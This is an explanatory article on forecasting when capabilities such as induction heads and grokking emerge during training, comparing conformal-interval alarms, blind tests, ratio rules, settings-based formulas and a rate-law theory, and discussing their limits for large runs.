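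$$k = \lceil 0.9\,(n+1) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose nine calibration runs have errors of 10, 20, 35, 40, 60, 75, 90, 110 and 140 steps. Then $k = 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the half-width is the ninth error, 140. If the alarm in a new run goes off at step 5,000, the point forecast is 5,975 and the interval runs from 5,835 to 6,115.

This works because the new run's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. It falls outside the interval only if it is the largest, which has a 10% chance. The new run must be like the nine calibration runs, as if it had been picked at random from all ten. If it uses a different learning rate, the guarantee no longer holds.

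Howe calibrated on 15 of the 30 seeds and tested on the other 15. With $n = 15$ the formula again gives the largest error, because $0.9 \times 16 = 14.4$ rounds up to 15. The intervals had a median width of 300 steps and contained the event in all 15 held-out runs. Intervals built around the loss threshold also covered their events, but gave only 50 steps of warning. Good coverage shows that the stated uncertainty is accurate, but the amount of warning depends on when the signal changes.

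### Two blind tests

The 15 held-out seeds were among the runs Howe had used to develop the rule, so they were not a blind test. A blind test requires every number in the rule to be fixed before the new runs exist. The rule was that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the previous-token score reached 0.10. Howe recorded this rule in a public code repository, then trained new networks and scored them once. A repository makes later changes visible, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering the rule with a third party.

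One test used wider networks and text with fewer repeats. The interval contained the event in all 10 runs, and 7 were needed to pass. The other test kept the original network but replaced the language's table of token probabilities, and the interval contained the event in 9 of 10 runs. The median leads were about 1,012 and 988 steps, respectively, close to the original 975. Howe had expected the fixed offset to be the weakest part of the rule because fitted numbers had failed to transfer between tasks in earlier work on grokking.

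### From a fixed offset to a fixed ratio

The offset did not hold when the pace of training changed. The gap between alarm and event became 2.27 times as long when the learning rate was halved and 2.35 times as long when the batch size was halved. At those ratios, a typical gap of 975 steps would grow to roughly 2,200 or 2,300 steps, far outside the interval.

Halving the batch size and halving the learning rate both lengthened the gap, which also rules out two simple explanations of it. If the gap depended only on how many examples the network had seen, halving the batch size would double it, but halving the learning rate would have no effect. If it depended only on the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the batch size wouldn't matter.

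What stayed roughly constant was the ratio. Across 80 runs with different settings and both languages, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, which gives

$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19\, t_{\text{alarm}}$$

Unlike Xu's lead-time power law, this rule needs only the alarm step, which the observer knows when the alarm goes off. But Howe found the rule by looking back over finished runs, so it had to be tested on new ones. The range fixed for that test was 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, just wide enough to cover every multiplier seen in the 80 runs. The multipliers for five new networks, trained at a new learning rate, all fell inside that range, between 1.160 and 1.226.

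The last column of this table gives the lowest true coverage compatible with each result, at 95% confidence.

| Test | Rule | Events inside the interval | True coverage could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, same settings | Fixed offset | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| Wider network, fewer repeats | Fixed offset, blind | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| New language | Fixed offset, blind | 9 of 10 | 61% |
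| New learning rate | Fixed ratio, blind | 5 of 5 | 55% |

The ratio test was easier to pass than the others because its interval is wide. For an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed offset gives an interval of 300 steps, while the ratio gives one of 1,375 steps, from step 6,105 to step 7,480. The events in all 30 original networks fell within a span of 1,750 steps, so someone who already knew those event times would gain little from the ratio interval when predicting a new run at the same settings.

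The forecast is more useful at new settings, where the old event times no longer apply. Even there, an observer at step 5,500 would know only that between 605 and 1,980 steps remained before the event, and the upper limit is more than three times the lower. The five test runs suggest that a narrower range might work, but it would need its own blind test.

### What failed on grokking

Before turning to language models, Howe applied the protocol to 466 grokking runs on either modular arithmetic or images of handwritten digits. Many used unusual training recipes that changed the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

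On the image task with ordinary recipes, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on held-out seeds, or 60% of the delay before grokking. It raised no false alarms in the negative runs that had learned the wrong structure. But it failed when Howe trained it only on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with changed recipes.

Part of the problem was weight size, which a forecaster can use in ordinary runs to judge how far training has progressed and to help rule out runs that won't grok. Some of the changed recipes held the weights at a size where ordinary networks never generalise, but these networks still did. A forecaster that relied on weight size alone had a median lead of zero. The combined forecaster also failed, because the new recipes disrupted the measurements that had kept its false alarms low.

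A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning under the new recipes, but it was prone to false alarms in networks that had learned similar structure without generalising. The best compromise combined this probe with a range of weight sizes taken from earlier experiments on the mechanism, rather than a range fitted to the ordinary runs. This combination still gave 12,400 steps of warning, with no misses. A developer who tunes a monitor to avoid false alarms on one recipe should therefore test it again after changing the recipe.

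The signal with the 34,200-step lead, which turned out to respond largely to the experimenter's interventions, also came from these experiments. Such a signal can easily mislead. Suppose half the runs receive a treatment that speeds up grokking and also changes the network's internal activity. A signal that responds only to that change will separate fast runs from slow ones very well, but it won't distinguish between two treated runs. Checking the forecasts separately within each recipe would reveal the problem.

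### Forecasts from the settings alone

A forecaster can also do without internal signals. Aoyama and colleagues predict the number of updates before induction heads form from the batch size $B$ (in sequences) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence):

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23%, and doubling the context size cuts it by about 35%. The number of weights in the model makes no detectable difference. Across the 35 models used to fit the formula, predicted and observed times, measured in training tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. When the researchers repeatedly fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the other seven, it usually explained 80% to 90% of the variation.

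The formula gives about 400 updates for the Pythia models, which were trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Howe found no copying in these models at step 512 and strong copying at step 1,000. The formula's estimate looks somewhat early, but the disagreement may be small because Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise in the induction score.

This forecast is available before training starts, but it is the same for every seed. In the 30 copying networks, the latest event step was 1.31 times the earliest, just above the minimum spread of 1.3 that Howe had required in advance. So the settings largely determine when the event happens, and the previous-token head accounts for most of the modest variation that remains.

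Aoyama and colleagues also trained three seeds at each of six settings and found little variation between seeds. But after the first 100 million training tokens, their checkpoints were 100 million tokens apart, which could hide differences. They trained their own models at a single learning rate, so the formula has no learning-rate term, though Howe's results suggest that it needs one.

### A rate law for forming circuits

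Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tries to derive the timing from a theory. A circuit is a group of components, such as attention heads, that together perform a function. In this theory a circuit forms like the first crystal in a cooling liquid: its last missing parts have to line up by chance at the same moment, and getting all but one right achieves nothing. The rate of formation is

$$J = N\,\nu\,\sigma(c)\,e^{-\beta K} - D$$

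Here $N$ is the number of places where the circuit could form and $\nu$ is how often an attempt occurs. The drive $\sigma(c)$ depends on the share $c$ of training data that rewards the ability. $K$ is the number of parts that must align, $\beta$ is the penalty for each part, and $D$ is the rate at which partly formed circuits fall apart.

A previous-token head counts as one part, and the full induction circuit as two. If everything else is equal and $D$ is negligible, the ratio of their average formation times is $e^{\beta(K-1)}$, or $e^{\beta}$ for $K = 2$. Dong fitted this ratio to five Pythia models and got 1.241, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.22. With the ratio fixed, the predictions for six other Pythia models were all within 25% of the observed times, with a median error of 5%. OLMo-1B, from a different family, had a ratio of 1.244.

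The 5% figure is less impressive than it looks because Dong estimates when each head's score crosses 0.5 by interpolating between public checkpoints. In Howe's measurements of Pythia, the previous-token score was only 0.37 at step 512, and the model could already copy at the next checkpoint, step 1,000. If Dong's scores are similar, both crossings fall between these two checkpoints, so an observer couldn't have dated the first until the second had happened.

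Dong also reports a real forecast, because it uses only one attention score at step 512, before the models can copy. All six predictions were again within 25%, with a median error of 12.8%. A constant guess is the obvious baseline. For models whose copying begins between steps 512 and 1,000, guessing step 715 every time would never be off by more than about 40%, and would usually be much closer. Scores from random heads gave errors of 42.5%, so they are a weaker baseline than this guess.

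The theory alone also doesn't justify forecasts for individual runs. It treats the wait for a circuit as memoryless, so the time already spent waiting has no bearing on the time left. The ratio then connects average waits, and a single run could differ greatly from the average. Forecasting one run requires its early and late stages to share a common pace. Dong finds this in small networks, with a correlation of 0.89 between successive stages, but it doesn't follow from the rate equation.

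The rate law also forecasts whether an ability will appear. Dong continued training a 70-million-weight Pythia model on text mixed with repeated passages. Induction heads formed in none of 12 runs when repeats made up 26% or less of the mix, and in 4 of 5 runs at 28%. With constants fixed in advance, the law predicted formation times for two new combinations of settings to within 8.4% and 1.3%. For a third, close to the minimum share of repeats, it was off by 112%. A developer would most need the forecast near that minimum, because a small change in the data there determines whether the ability appears.

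### Is the timing unpredictable?

Dong presents these results as a counterexample to two papers from June 2026, but they conflict less than that suggests.

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analyse a single attention head that learns to copy the previous token. With little training data, the best solution is to attend equally to every position. At about 300 training sequences, the best solution switches abruptly to attending to the previous token. The first solution doesn't gradually turn into the second as that point approaches, so they conclude that there is "no precursor signal" and that the onset can't be predicted from observable quantities. In linear attention, a simplified form of attention, the change is gradual and could be tracked.

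Their theory is about the previous-token head, which is the signal in Howe's forecasts. That head may be impossible to predict, but the induction head may still be predictable once the previous-token head has started to form. They also compare networks trained on different amounts of data, not successive steps of one training run. Their formula uses the sequence length, the vocabulary size and a few other settings to predict how much data the switch requires, so in their model the switch is unpredictable only to someone who watches the head without knowing those settings.

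Baherwani and colleagues find that abilities in Pythia models appear at different steps depending on the seed, and describe this variation as random. The timing in Howe's 30 networks was random in the same sense, since only the seeds differed, yet the previous-token head predicted it about 975 steps ahead. A seed can determine an event's timing long before the event occurs, which leaves time for a signal to appear.

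They also took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had an ability and inserted them into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the ability. This makes attention patterns a natural thing to monitor. But the experiment compares neighbouring checkpoints, so it doesn't show that the patterns change early enough to give a warning.

### Why public checkpoints aren't enough

Public models do support the order of events. In all five Pythia models that Howe examined, the previous-token head formed before copying began. Their copying advantage was about 0.02 nats at step 512 and 9.7 nats at step 1,000. OLMo-1, an earlier model from the developer of OLMo-2, showed the same order. At 8 billion tokens, its previous-token score was 0.43, but its copying advantage was 0.71 nats, below the required 2 nats. The copying advantage passed that level by 12 billion tokens.

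The five Pythia models can't show whether the signal forecasts differences between seeds, because each configuration was run with only one seed. All five used the same batch and context sizes, and all started to copy between the same two checkpoints.

*PolyPythias* provides ten seeds per size, but its checkpoints have the same gap between steps 512 and 1,000. If induction heads form at step 600 in one run and step 900 in another, both are recorded as forming at the same step. *PolyPythias* mentions an older set of ten GPT-2 runs with 600 checkpoints each, which might distinguish such runs if enough of the checkpoints come early.

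Abilities that appear later in training may offer a better test. Baherwani and colleagues found that some of the smaller Pythia models learned a simple repetition task at widely different steps, while others of the same size never learned it. These runs differ only in their seed and outcome, so they are nearly ideal controls for one another. A checkpoint every 1,000 steps might be frequent enough when the transitions are far apart. A researcher could fix a prediction rule using some of the seeds and score it on the rest without training any new models.

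The Pythia results also count against using the 1.19 ratio without recalibrating it. Howe reports that the previous-token alarm led by one to eight checkpoints. Even a two-checkpoint lead would put the alarm at step 256 or earlier. Copying began after step 512, so the ratio of event step to alarm step would be more than 2, well above the range of 1.11 to 1.36. Dong's ratio of 1.241 is close to 1.19, but the two rules use different thresholds, so the similarity may be a coincidence. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published independent replication of Howe's forecasts for individual seeds.

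### A developer with one large run

Howe trained all the small language models for these tests on one consumer graphics card. A developer can't train its largest model 30 times to learn how long after an alarm the ability usually appears. It also has no equally large runs in which the ability never appears, so it can't measure a false-alarm rate at that scale.

There may also be no signal to watch. Researchers knew how induction heads work before anyone used previous-token heads to forecast them. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody has identified a comparable precursor.

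Howe suggests calibrating on many smaller runs and building a library of runs designed to block the ability, including some in which the precursor is useful for another reason. This is a practical way to discard bad signals with little compute, but it can't guarantee the interval's coverage for the large run, because a split-conformal interval is only valid for runs like those used to calibrate it. The large run would also produce only one hit or miss, and an interval with just 50% coverage would hit half the time.
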